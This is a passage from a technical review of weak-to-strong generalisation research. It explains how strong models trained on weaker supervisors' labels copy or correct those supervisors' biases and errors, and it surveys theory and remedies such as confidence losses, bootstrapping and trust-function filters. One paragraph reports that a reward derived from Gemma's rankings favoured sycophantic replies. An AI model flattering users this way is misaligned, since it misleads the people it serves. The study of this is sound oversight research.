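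The theory assumes a fairly benign bias, though. The supervisor makes errors because its training labels were noisy and too few, and with unlimited labelled pictures it would learn the correct rule whatever the mix of groups. A labeller that would still judge by the background alone after a million examples is a harder case.

Students gained more when they and their supervisors represented the misleading feature differently, which fits the earlier finding that students learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. In the theory, such a student can also have equal error on both groups despite a biased supervisor, provided the student's own data are balanced. The supervisor's bias can still make the student less accurate on both groups.

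### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where the two minority shares differ, and it doesn't require anyone to mark which pictures are typical. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they rank the training pictures by the student's confidence, keep the fraction with the highest confidence and train the student again on the supervisor's labels for those pictures.

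The second round also uses a more forgiving penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor, called generalised cross-entropy. If p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, the penalty is

(1 − p^q) / q

The constant q controls how heavily the formula penalises the student for giving the supervisor's label a low probability. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes the usual penalty, −log p. If the student gives the label a probability of only 1%, the usual penalty is 4.6, but with q = 0.7 it is about 1.4. At 90%, both penalties are about 0.1. The student is therefore under less pressure to adopt a label to which it gives a very low probability.

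The method improved average accuracy over plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. The largest effect was on Waterbirds with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, where worst-group accuracy rose by 32% relative to plain training. The method also did better on Waterbirds than the confidence loss from the OpenAI paper.

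When the supervisor was biased, the student became better at atypical pictures largely because it trained on fewer of them. The pictures on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting them therefore discarded many atypical pictures, together with their bad labels. On Waterbirds, training on all the pictures instead would have lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to the usual penalty would have lowered it by only 2.4.

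Discarding labels adds no information about the minority group, so this works only if the student has some knowledge that the bad labels would otherwise override. Confidence would also be a poor guide if the student had already learned the supervisor's error confidently, which could happen during the first round when errors are as easy to learn as the rule about prompt length.

Results in practice may also be somewhat worse than those reported. Liu and colleagues searched for the best settings and, where necessary, held back part of the balanced, correctly labelled test data for validation. They also allowed only smaller fractions when the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced. Someone without correct labels might not know which settings to choose, or that the supervisor was the biased one.

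### Whether social biases pass to the student

Most methods for removing bias, including those for spurious features, assume the researcher knows roughly what the bias is. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as an especially hard version of the problem because the bias is unknown. Gender bias is easier to study, since researchers can name it in advance and measure it in both the supervisor and the student.

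In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a stronger model inherits a weaker one's unfairness. They had a model with 14 million parameters supervise one with 410 million on the task of predicting from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicted to be high earners.

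| Fairness penalty applied to | Result |
|---|---|
| neither model | student as unfair as its supervisor |
| the supervisor only | both fairer, but the student no fairer than its supervisor |
| both models | student fairer than its supervisor |

The penalty discouraged predictions that varied with sex. It reduced unfairness by up to 60%, or about 3 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5%. The pattern also held for three other pairs of model sizes.

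Without any penalty, the student's greater capability made it better than its supervisor at handling unusual writing styles and text deliberately altered to mislead it, but did not make it fairer.

It is less clear that the student copied an error. More men than women earned over $50,000 in 1994, so even a perfectly accurate model would have shown a difference. The student may have learned this real difference, and the measure can't distinguish that from an error about women's earnings. The experiment is better evidence that a stronger student does not remove a disparity on its own than that it inherits its supervisor's mistakes.

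In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a gender bias into preference labels. Their models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed only the person's name and pronouns. Where a label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, they reversed it with a chosen probability. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the replies for fine-tuning a language model.

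With standard neural reward models, the final model inherited the bias, recommending stereotypical jobs more often as the researchers reversed more labels. It also increasingly matched people with films that their gender tended to rate more highly, although it had trained only on jobs. A systematic error can therefore affect questions that the labeller never saw, and testing the final model only on job recommendations would have underestimated the bias.

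The bias came from the researchers rather than from a less capable model, so the setup was not weak-to-strong training. The same is true of some related work on synthetic data. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mixes biased model-written examples with unbiased real ones and studies how the mixture affects models trained on it. It cites earlier work suggesting that such training can amplify a bias as well as pass it on. None of these experiments measures how a specific human prejudice changes as the student becomes more capable, which would most directly test the original worry.

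Gaebler and colleagues also found a bias that they had not planted. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B rank replies according to Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here meant rating a text more highly when the user said they liked it. The reward derived from Gemma's rankings was nevertheless higher for sycophantic replies. Rankings that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made from the same constitution did not produce this bias.

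The researchers could see the problem because they had built this reward from a rubric, a list of separately scored behaviours with a weight for each. When they turned the weight for sycophancy into a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to the user's opinion, even on a type of text that they had left out of training.

The rubric also largely blocked the planted gender bias. Its item for treating comparable people differently did not record which gender benefited, so the reward model could learn to penalise unequal treatment but had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypical recommendations. The final model's behaviour changed little as the labels became more biased. This protection depends on the rubric omitting which gender benefited, and the reward model could still learn the bias through another item if that item correlated with stereotypical recommendations.

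## Which errors pass to the student: the mathematics

The rubric kept out most of the planted gender bias because the reward model could not directly express a preference for stereotypical jobs. For simple students, learning theory makes this idea exact by dividing the supervisor's error into a part that the student can express, and therefore inherits in full, and a part that it cannot express and drops.

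### The part of an error that a student inherits

Suppose the task is to score answers, and the penalty for a wrong score is its squared difference from the true score. Let f be the true score as a function of the input, and let the supervisor's labels be f + e, where the error e also depends on the input. ||e||² is the average of e² over all inputs.

A student that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can produce only some functions. These form a subspace S, so adding two of them or rescaling one gives another function in S. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over all inputs. Every function is the sum of its projection onto S, which is the closest function the student can produce, and a remainder that is orthogonal to everything in S. P maps a function to its projection, and Q maps it to its remainder.

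With unlimited labels, training finds the function in S that is closest to f + e, which is its projection. If the truth f lies in S, then Pf = f and the rest follows:

- the student predicts P(f + e) = f + Pe
- the student's error is ||Pe||²
- the supervisor's error is ||e||² = ||Pe||² + ||Qe||², by Pythagoras's theorem
- the student's gain over the supervisor is the difference, ||Qe||²

For example, let u be +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, and let v be +1 or −1 depending on how the supervisor splits the rare words in an answer. Suppose all four combinations of u and v are equally common. The student has a feature for length, and none of its features correlate with the word splitting, so u lies in S and v is orthogonal to S.

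| Supervisor's error | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = u + 2v | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 | 4 |
| e = 2u + v | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 | 1 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one student ends up with four times the other's error. Both u and v are systematic errors, but the student learns only the one it can represent.

If we compute PGR from squared errors instead of accuracies, it equals the share of the supervisor's squared error that lies outside S, because the ceiling model makes no errors here. That share is 0.8 for the first supervisor and 0.2 for the second.

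A less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher. One with an error of 3v has a squared error of 9, but its student would be perfect. Li and Cai show that this matters when a developer combines several supervisors. Weighting them by their own accuracy gives almost no weight to a supervisor whose errors are large but mostly outside S, even though the student would have filtered those errors out. The excess error over the ceiling model can then be arbitrarily many times larger than with the best weighting.

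The identity helps explain the experiments with artificial supervisors. Random label errors are uncorrelated with every function of the input, so with enough examples they drop out. The linear students could use every feature that their supervisors used, so the supervisor's whole function lay in S and none of its errors dropped out. Adding the supervisor's answer to the prompt gave a language model a similarly easy way to reproduce every error. These students were classifiers trained on limited data, so the identity applies to them only approximately.

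### Gain and disagreement

The student's remaining disagreement with its training labels, once training has found the best fit, is called the misfit. In the example it equals ||Qe||², which is also the gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

They assume that the student can represent the truth and that its possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Every subspace is convex, but a convex set, unlike a subspace, can have edges.

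The proof compares three points: the truth, the supervisor and the student. In a subspace, the lines from the student to the other two meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the gain equals the misfit. In a convex set, the angle can be wider but not narrower. If it were narrower, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor while keeping it in the set, but the student is already the closest point in the set to the supervisor. A wider angle puts the supervisor further from the truth than a right angle would, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

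In the researchers' experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties, the gain closely matched the misfit. They kept each model's internal features fixed and trained only a final linear layer, as the theory requires.

The result is attractive because measuring misfit requires no correct labels. However, the guarantee weakens quickly if the student can't represent the truth exactly. If the student's best possible function has a squared error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01, that amount is 0.1 times some constant, which could be larger than the gain. Limited data adds another term, inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

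Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They also point out that the functions available to a strong model usually don't form a convex set. They instead average k strong models, which leaves an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

### When the student cannot represent the truth

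Li and Cai drop the requirement that f lies in S. The student still learns P(f + e), but it now differs from the truth by Pe − Qf. The two parts are orthogonal, so:

- student's error = ||Qf||² + ||Pe||²
- gain = ||Qe||² − ||Qf||²

The new term ||Qf||² measures the part of the truth that the student can't represent. It is also the ceiling model's error, since training on correct labels wouldn't remove it. The student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more than ||Qf||² of the supervisor's error.

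If ||Qf||² is 2, the two students' errors in the example rise from 1 and 4 to 3 and 6. The second student is now worse than its supervisor, whose error is still 5. Li and Cai give a two-dimensional example with the same figures.

Misfit is then no longer a reliable measure of gain. If the supervisor is perfect (e = 0), the student still disagrees with it by ||Qf||², entirely because the student failed to learn part of the truth. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student rejected errors or that it missed correct information, and we cannot tell which from unlabelled data alone.

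The formulas also change if the student doesn't fully project its labels onto S, as when a training method shrinks predictions towards zero, which many do. Suppose a student shrinks everything by 10%, while its supervisor exaggerates every true score by 10%. The student predicts 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the truth, whereas the same model trained on correct labels would predict only 0.9 times. An error in the labels can thus cancel an error in the student, so the student can be more accurate than the ceiling model.

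### Neighbouring examples with correct labels

Classification needs a different argument, because a classifier can't partly copy a wrong label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask whether the student could copy a wrong label without also getting similar examples wrong.

They trained a student to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label otherwise. A favourable review that called the villain "horrible" could therefore be labelled negative.

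Two reviews count as neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. Suppose a paraphrase of the favourable review replaces "horrible" with "terrifying" and calls the film incredible, so the rule labels it correctly. A student that gives both versions the same answer can't match both labels. If most neighbours of the mislabelled reviews have correct labels, such a student fits the labels best by classifying the mislabelled reviews correctly. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

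The condition behind it is called expansion. It applies to every large enough group of correctly labelled reviews that the student classifies correctly and consistently with their neighbours. If the group contains a given share of all correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours must include at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.8, for example, a group containing half the correctly labelled reviews must have at least 40% of the mislabelled ones as neighbours.

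If α is the share of wrong labels in a class, and the student treats all neighbours alike, their bound simplifies to:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

The bound guarantees an improvement over the labels only when the disagreement is less than 1.5cα. The bound also includes a penalty for each input where the student's answer changes between neighbours, although another version of the theorem allows some inconsistency. The theory also assumes that fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong.

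The student was a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, SentenceBERT. It corrected the labels for negative reviews but not for positive ones:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
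| Student's error on labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, and the upper bounds come from a slightly tighter formula. The simple formula is enough to separate the two classes. For negative reviews, 1.5cα is about 14%, more than the 12% disagreement. For positive reviews, it is about 25%, less than the 29% disagreement.

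The last row shows what Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion, in which the student does well on inputs that the supervisor never labelled. If an unlabelled review has labelled paraphrases, a student that treats paraphrases alike extends their labels to it. The student made fewer errors on positive reviews that the rule had left unlabelled than on those it had labelled, perhaps because the unlabelled reviews were less likely to contain the misleading word.

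Errors break the condition when the mislabelled inputs are mostly neighbours of each other. If a labeller marks every long answer wrong, paraphrasing a long answer usually gives another long answer with the same wrong label. Then c is close to zero and the bound no longer guarantees any correction. The student may still correct the error, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the loss of the guarantee is consistent with the earlier experiment in which students quickly learned errors on the longest prompts.

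Which errors pass to the student also depends on the student's features. A classifier that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then fits every label perfectly, including the wrong ones, and is useless on reviews that contain neither word. Its answer changes when a paraphrase swaps one of those words, so correctly labelled neighbours don't correct its mistakes.

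Expansion is hard to check because estimating c requires knowing which labels are wrong, and finding its exact value is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues estimated c from repeated training runs, so the upper bounds in the table are estimates too.

### Regularisation

Under the projection identity, a student either inherits an error completely or drops it. Regularisation, which keeps the fit simple, can reduce even an error that the student can represent.

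*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor and a student with the same features. Both use ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The supervisor learns from correct scores with random noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's labels. With unlimited labels and no penalty, the student would copy the supervisor exactly.

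Suppose the true weights have a total squared size of 1, and an unregularised supervisor adds unrelated error with a total squared size of 0.25. A student that multiplies all the supervisor's weights by 0.8 also shrinks the true part of them, which adds an error of 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, but it reduces the inherited error to 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16. Its total error is 0.20, slightly less than the supervisor's 0.25.

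This works only if the supervisor has not already shrunk its weights enough. The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²γ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and γ is the number of features divided by the number of its training examples. Moniri and Hassani derived when the student can do better, for large numbers of features and examples:

| Supervisor's penalty | Student's training examples | Can the student beat the supervisor? |
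|---|---|---|
| at or above the best value | any number | no |
| below the best value | more than the number of features | yes, with a small enough penalty |
| below the best value | fewer than the number of features | sometimes, with a penalty in a middle range |

The student removes noise that the supervisor fitted by accident. The errors that come from fitting this noise are systematic but have no common cause, unlike those that come from a labeller's mistaken belief about long answers. Shrinking all the weights slightly is a crude way to correct such a belief.

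A student can do better still if it shrinks some weights more than others. In a second version of the model, the student's penalty is heaviest on features that matter little for the task, and the student can then beat even a supervisor with the best possible ordinary ridge penalty. Moniri and Hassani suggest that good pretraining could give a model a similar preference for the features that matter.

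### Training time

Stopping early has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. For a linear student that starts from zero, the share of a component it has copied after time t is

1 − e^(−ψt)

where ψ is the speed at which the student learns that component. Suppose the student can now represent both u and v, but learns u at speed 1 and v at speed 0.01. At time 10 it has copied almost all of u and about 10% of v. If the supervisor's error is u + 2v and the student has already learned the truth, the student's squared error is about 1.04. By time 1,000 it has copied both components, and its error is 5, the same as the supervisor's.

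The same schedule helps little when the supervisor's error is 2u + v. At time 10 the student's error is already about 4, because most of the supervisor's error lies in u, which the student learns quickly.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses an infinitely wide student network that learns from a supervisor with a limited number of neurons. Only the output weights can change. If the student trains for long enough, it reproduces the supervisor. If it stops early, its error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, but no lower. For example, if the supervisor misses 10% of the target's variance, the student could miss as little as about 1%. The analysis uses approximate formulas for the behaviour of random networks, and these formulas agreed closely with simulations. The improvement can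 be smaller when the target has several components that need different stopping times.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes how a student can correct labels early in training even when its features change. In the paper's model, some inputs contain an easy cue, some a hard cue and some both, much as a photograph of a dog may show the face, the tail or both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use the easy cue but does no better than chance when the hard cue appears alone. The student is a nonlinear network that can use either cue.

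The supervisor correctly labels photographs with both cues because of the face, and the student learns from those labels what a tail looks like. The student can then recognise dogs from the tail alone, where the supervisor was guessing. The paper proves that, with enough data, a student whose training is stopped at the right time gives the correct answer for every training example, including those with wrong labels. The proof requires inputs with both cues to be much more common than those with only the hard cue.

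The later harm appears in simulations but is not part of the proof. It probably happens because the correct labels have little further effect on the student's weights once the student fits them, while the wrong labels still produce large errors in training. The wrong labels therefore increasingly drive the updates, and the student starts to lose what it had learned about the hard cue.

A test on modified images of handwritten digits was consistent with this account, but the evidence is weak. The supervisors were right about 86% of the time. Over five runs, students trained for a fixed 300 epochs averaged 84.6% with 500 labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. In most cases, the results varied by several points between runs.

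*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a linear student with the same features as its supervisor can beat the supervisor without a penalty or early stopping, if the number of labels is in the right range. In that range, the student has too little information to reproduce the supervisor exactly, and what it fails to reproduce may be mostly noise. With fewer labels it misses the truth as well, and with more it copies the noise.

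### What the supervisor cannot represent

None of these filters can restore information missing from the labels. Suppose a review's true score depends on its plain meaning and on whether the review is sarcastic, but the supervisor has no features that correlate with sarcasm. Even the best possible supervisor will then score reviews by their plain meaning alone. A linear student that can detect sarcasm learns to ignore it, because using it would worsen its fit to the labels.

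Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*What Makes a Strong Model?*, 2026) call such gaps blind spots. They compare a student trained on unlimited labels from the best possible supervisor with the same student trained on correct labels. The first student's squared error is larger by the squared size of the part of the truth that the student can represent but the supervisor cannot. More labels don't reduce this extra error. In the sarcasm example, the student could have been perfect with correct labels but ends up no better than its supervisor.

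If the supervisor leaves out a part b of the truth, its error is e = −b. By the projection identity, the student inherits all of this error if b lies in S. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* arrives at a similar quantity for models' main internal features, namely what the supervisor can't learn but the student can.

Wu and colleagues also analyse errors that come from the supervisor's limited training. The student copies these errors fully in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction of them in the others. They use this to prove that a student with enough labels will beat its supervisor, and that with the right amount of training its PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's own training data grows. The proof assumes that neither model has any blind spots and that the truth involves only a few directions. The result of almost full recovery therefore applies to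 noise in the supervisor's training, not to errors that would limit how well the student can perform.

### Whether a more capable student inherits more

A more capable student can represent more functions, including more of the supervisor's errors. By the projection identity, if S already contains the truth, enlarging S can only raise ||Pe||² or leave it unchanged. Yet in OpenAI's experiments, larger language models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

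Part of the answer is that a larger student may also represent more of the truth. Take the supervisor with the error u + 2v again, and let w be a part of the truth with a squared size of 2, orthogonal to both. The table shows three students that can all represent the rest of the truth:

| Student can also represent | Truth missed | Error inherited | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | 3 |
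| u and w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u, w and v | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Adding w helps and adding v hurts, so the effect of using a larger model depends on what it becomes able to represent. Larger language models may likewise have repeated fewer of the labeller's mistakes because they had more knowledge, not because they were less prone to copying.

A student may be able to represent an error without having learned it. A larger pretrained model may learn the correct rule from a few labels but need much more training to imitate a small model's peculiar mistakes. In that case, it copies fewer of those mistakes at first and more if training continues. This fits the finding that students much larger than their supervisors often improved early and then got worse.

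Pretraining also changes the student's starting prediction, which the formulas above set to zero. In the linear model, a student that has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a label component keeps a share e^(−ψt) of its starting prediction for that component. If a large pretrained model starts closer to the truth, it will stay closer on the components it learns slowly.

Some evidence supports treating strength as more than capacity. Charikar and colleagues found that with little data, a less expressive model could learn better features and so should count as the stronger one. Wu and colleagues found that pretrained vision models that did better on a task needed fewer feature directions to keep 90% of their performance. They argue that a strong student concentrates what it needs for a task in a few directions, which it can learn before it picks up the supervisor's noise.

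These explanations are plausible, but they were not predictions. The same theory allows larger models to copy either fewer or more errors, depending on how quickly a student learns the truth and the errors, so the observed trend is weak evidence for it. A better test would train students of several sizes on many more labels, for longer, and compare each with its own ceiling model. If the training-speed explanation is right, the larger students' advantage should shrink and might eventually reverse.

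### Assumptions that fail for language models

The projection identity requires a linear learner, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set. Li and Cai note that this holds for a linear layer on fixed features, with or without a ridge penalty, and for gradient descent from zero stopped at a fixed time. Linearity fails if the developer adjusts the training settings to suit the labels, or fine-tunes a whole nonlinear network. Fine-tuning the whole network also leaves no fixed subspace S, because it changes the features and therefore which errors the student can easily express.

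Most of the theory keeps the features fixed. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains by updating the whole model than by training only a final linear layer, so theories with fixed features leave out part of the effect. In a third model, they let the features change in a single training step. The student learned an easy, task-specific component from its supervisor and kept a hard component from pretraining that the supervisor could not have taught. This is closer to what people hope for from language models, and it shows that gaps in a supervisor's knowledge need not limit a student that already has the missing knowledge and doesn't unlearn it.

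The linear theory may still be a reasonable approximation in some cases. Moniri and Hassani, as well as Wu and colleagues, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a language model behaved much like training a linear model on fixed features. This is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs that change the model very little than for long runs, where copying is the greater concern.

Squared error is also a poor guide to the number of copied mistakes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", and the supervisor's error pulls the student's probability for "yes" down from 0.95 to 0.6. The student inherits a large error but still answers correctly. On a closer question, a much smaller shift, from 0.52 to 0.48, would make the answer wrong. An inherited bias may therefore produce wrong answers first on borderline questions, even if it affects the student's probabilities everywhere.

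## Training methods meant to reduce copying

Plain fine-tuning treats every weak label as correct. For the student to copy fewer errors, training needs another way to identify which labels to ignore, such as the student's prior knowledge, a filter, or a set of trusted labels. Each of these can also be wrong, so the choice affects which systematic errors remain.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues let the student act partly as its own labeller. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and f the student's. The confidence loss is

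loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when f equals the target. The term h is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, and α is the weight on that answer. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α, the weight on the student's own answer, is 0.75. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer. The loss on this example falls from 1.19 to 0.47.

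α starts at zero, so the student first learns from the labels alone. Over the first fifth of training, α rises steadily to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", because their datasets contained equal numbers of each answer. This choice of threshold usually made little difference but helped considerably in a few cases.

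Once α reaches 0.5, the target for a single example can no longer be closer to the supervisor's answer than to the student's. Even if the supervisor in the example were certain of "no", the target at α = 0.75 would still be 0.75. The labels therefore influence the student mostly early in training, and later training largely reinforces the student's existing predictions. This works if the student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's errors.

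With the smallest supervisors and the largest students, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a handful of settings they matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisors. They also overfitted less. When students were much larger than their supervisors, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added 0.15 to PGR under plain training but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

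The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels. It recovered very little when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt, probably because the student could learn to copy that answer before training gave much weight to its own predictions.

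The threshold can introduce another systematic error. If the true share of "yes" answers is not half, the researchers recommend estimating it from the supervisor's predictions. A supervisor that predicts "no" too often would then pass that bias to the stronger model through the threshold as well as the labels. Thresholding is also practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

### Other attempts to keep the student's knowledge

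In the same study, Burns and colleagues tried several more familiar ways of limiting what a student learns: stronger penalties on large weights, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and restricting fine-tuning to a small set of added parameters. None of these improved on plain fine-tuning, nor did the forgiving penalty that Liu and colleagues later used against misleading backgrounds.

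In one set of experiments, researchers had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that this should help when paraphrases of a mislabelled question have correct labels. It brought no improvement on the language datasets tested, possibly because a paraphrase often keeps whatever misled the supervisor. The experiments were preliminary and not thoroughly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method.

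For reward modelling, the researchers got better results by first training the student to predict the text of the chat replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred, and then fine-tuning it on the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also stopped the student's training at the point where it scored best against correct labels, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4.

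The extra training contained no preference labels, but some replies came from people or stronger models. The student may therefore have learned what good replies look like from text that a weak supervisor could not have written. Training only on replies from weaker models would test this.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap between supervisor and student with several narrow ones. A small model labels examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new examples for an even larger one. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, where plain training worked fairly well across narrow gaps and poorly across wide ones. They used two intermediate models before the final student, and each round of training used 50,000 new puzzles.

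Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. As students grew, accuracy levelled off under plain training but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. The researchers note that PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between labeller and student widened, so splitting the gap into smaller steps was less useful.

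Bootstrapping adds no outside information about which labels are wrong. In the linear theory, the first student learns the projection of the labels onto the functions it can produce. If each later student can also produce all of those functions, then with unlimited labels it copies its predecessor exactly, and the last student makes the same errors as the first. The improvement in chess therefore probably depended on things the theory leaves out, such as what the models had already learned about chess and the limited number of puzzles.

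If the first student copies an error, that error becomes part of the next student's labels. The next student may still avoid it because of what it has already learned, but the labels don't show which of the first student's answers were improvements and which were copied mistakes.

### Filtering labels

A developer can also discard doubtful labels before training, most simply by keeping only those the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when only about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not once their accuracy reached roughly 70% to 80%. This filter also keeps any mistakes the supervisor makes confidently.

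*Trust Functions* trains a small neural network as a filter that estimates the probability that a supervisor's label is correct. The network's input is the activity in the supervisor's last layer at the final token of its answer. The hope is that this internal activity can reveal a mistake even if the answer looks confident.

Training the filter requires questions with known correct answers. The supervisor answers them, the researchers mark each answer right or wrong, and the filter learns to predict the marks. It then scores the supervisor's answers to unlabelled questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

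The table gives the accuracy of four students, in percent. All the selection methods within a column supplied the same number of examples.

| Student's training | Multiple choice: OLMo 2 1B to 13B | Maths: Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | Chess: Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Chess: OLMo 2 1B to 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 45.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 43.0 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Supervisor's most confident labels | 75.1 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 40.7 |
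| Labels with the highest filter scores | 80.9 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 51.7 | 39.9 | 54.5 |

In the first two columns, the filter recovered almost all the benefit of correct labels. *Trust Functions* measures this recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, not the supervisor's, so its figures are not PGRs. On the multiple-choice questions, where the supervisor scored only 43.1%, random weak labels would have a PGR of 0.83, largely because the student was already much better than its supervisor before training. Measuring from the untrained student shows more clearly what the labels contributed.

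In chess, the Qwen3 student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Replacing the supervisor's moves with the official solutions on the same puzzles barely changed accuracy, which was 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but choosing puzzles of similar difficulty at random did not reproduce the gain for the larger students. With the OLMo 2 models, filtered labels still gave much worse results than correct ones.

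Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. On chess, a chain of Qwen3 models reached 48.2% with labels filtered at every step, compared with 39.1% without filtering. Filtering at every step was possible because the chess dataset was large enough to supply solved puzzles for new filters as well as examples for new students.

### How many correct labels the filter needs

The researchers tested this on chess by varying the number of solved puzzles used to train the filter. They measured the filter's quality by AUC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

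| Solved puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

A thousand correct labels were enough to train a usable filter, but the best filter needed 50,000. The researchers didn't report accuracies for students trained with the weaker filters, so the test doesn't show how few labels would be enough to reduce copying. For the multiple-choice experiments, they trained the filter on MMLU, a benchmark with about 100,000 labelled examples, then applied it to five other benchmarks.

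The experiments used correct labels in other ways too. The chess supervisors first trained on 10,000 solved puzzles to learn to produce valid moves. On the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep, but not which ones.

In practice, a developer would have to choose the cut-off some other way. *Trust Functions* proposes checking a sample of labels from the new task and picking the lowest cut-off at which the share of wrong labels is probably below a chosen limit. With 3,000 checked chess puzzles and a limit of 10%, this method kept about 16% of the labels, and the error rate on other puzzles stayed below the limit. But the statistical guarantee applied only to a cut-off fixed in advance. After correcting for having tried 3,000 possible cut-offs, the lowest error rate that could be guaranteed was about 15%.

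### Confident mistakes and the limits of filtering

*Trust Functions* does not test the supervisor's confident mistakes separately, but its maths results give some indirect evidence about them. Training on the supervisor's most confident answers left the Llama student less accurate than no training or training on random answers, so confidence was a bad guide to correctness there. About 95% of the answers that the trained filter kept were right, and the student trained on them improved by more than 5 points. The filter therefore seems to have detected at least some mistakes that confidence missed.

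The filter was less successful on some other datasets. On olympiad-level maths problems, roughly 30% of the answers it kept from the Qwen3 supervisors were wrong. On a benchmark of questions about social situations, about a quarter of the answers it kept from the OLMo 2 supervisor were wrong, although every answer it kept on an elementary science benchmark was right. If people's errors are more like misjudging a social situation than forgetting a scientific fact, the science result is weak evidence of how well a filter would catch them.

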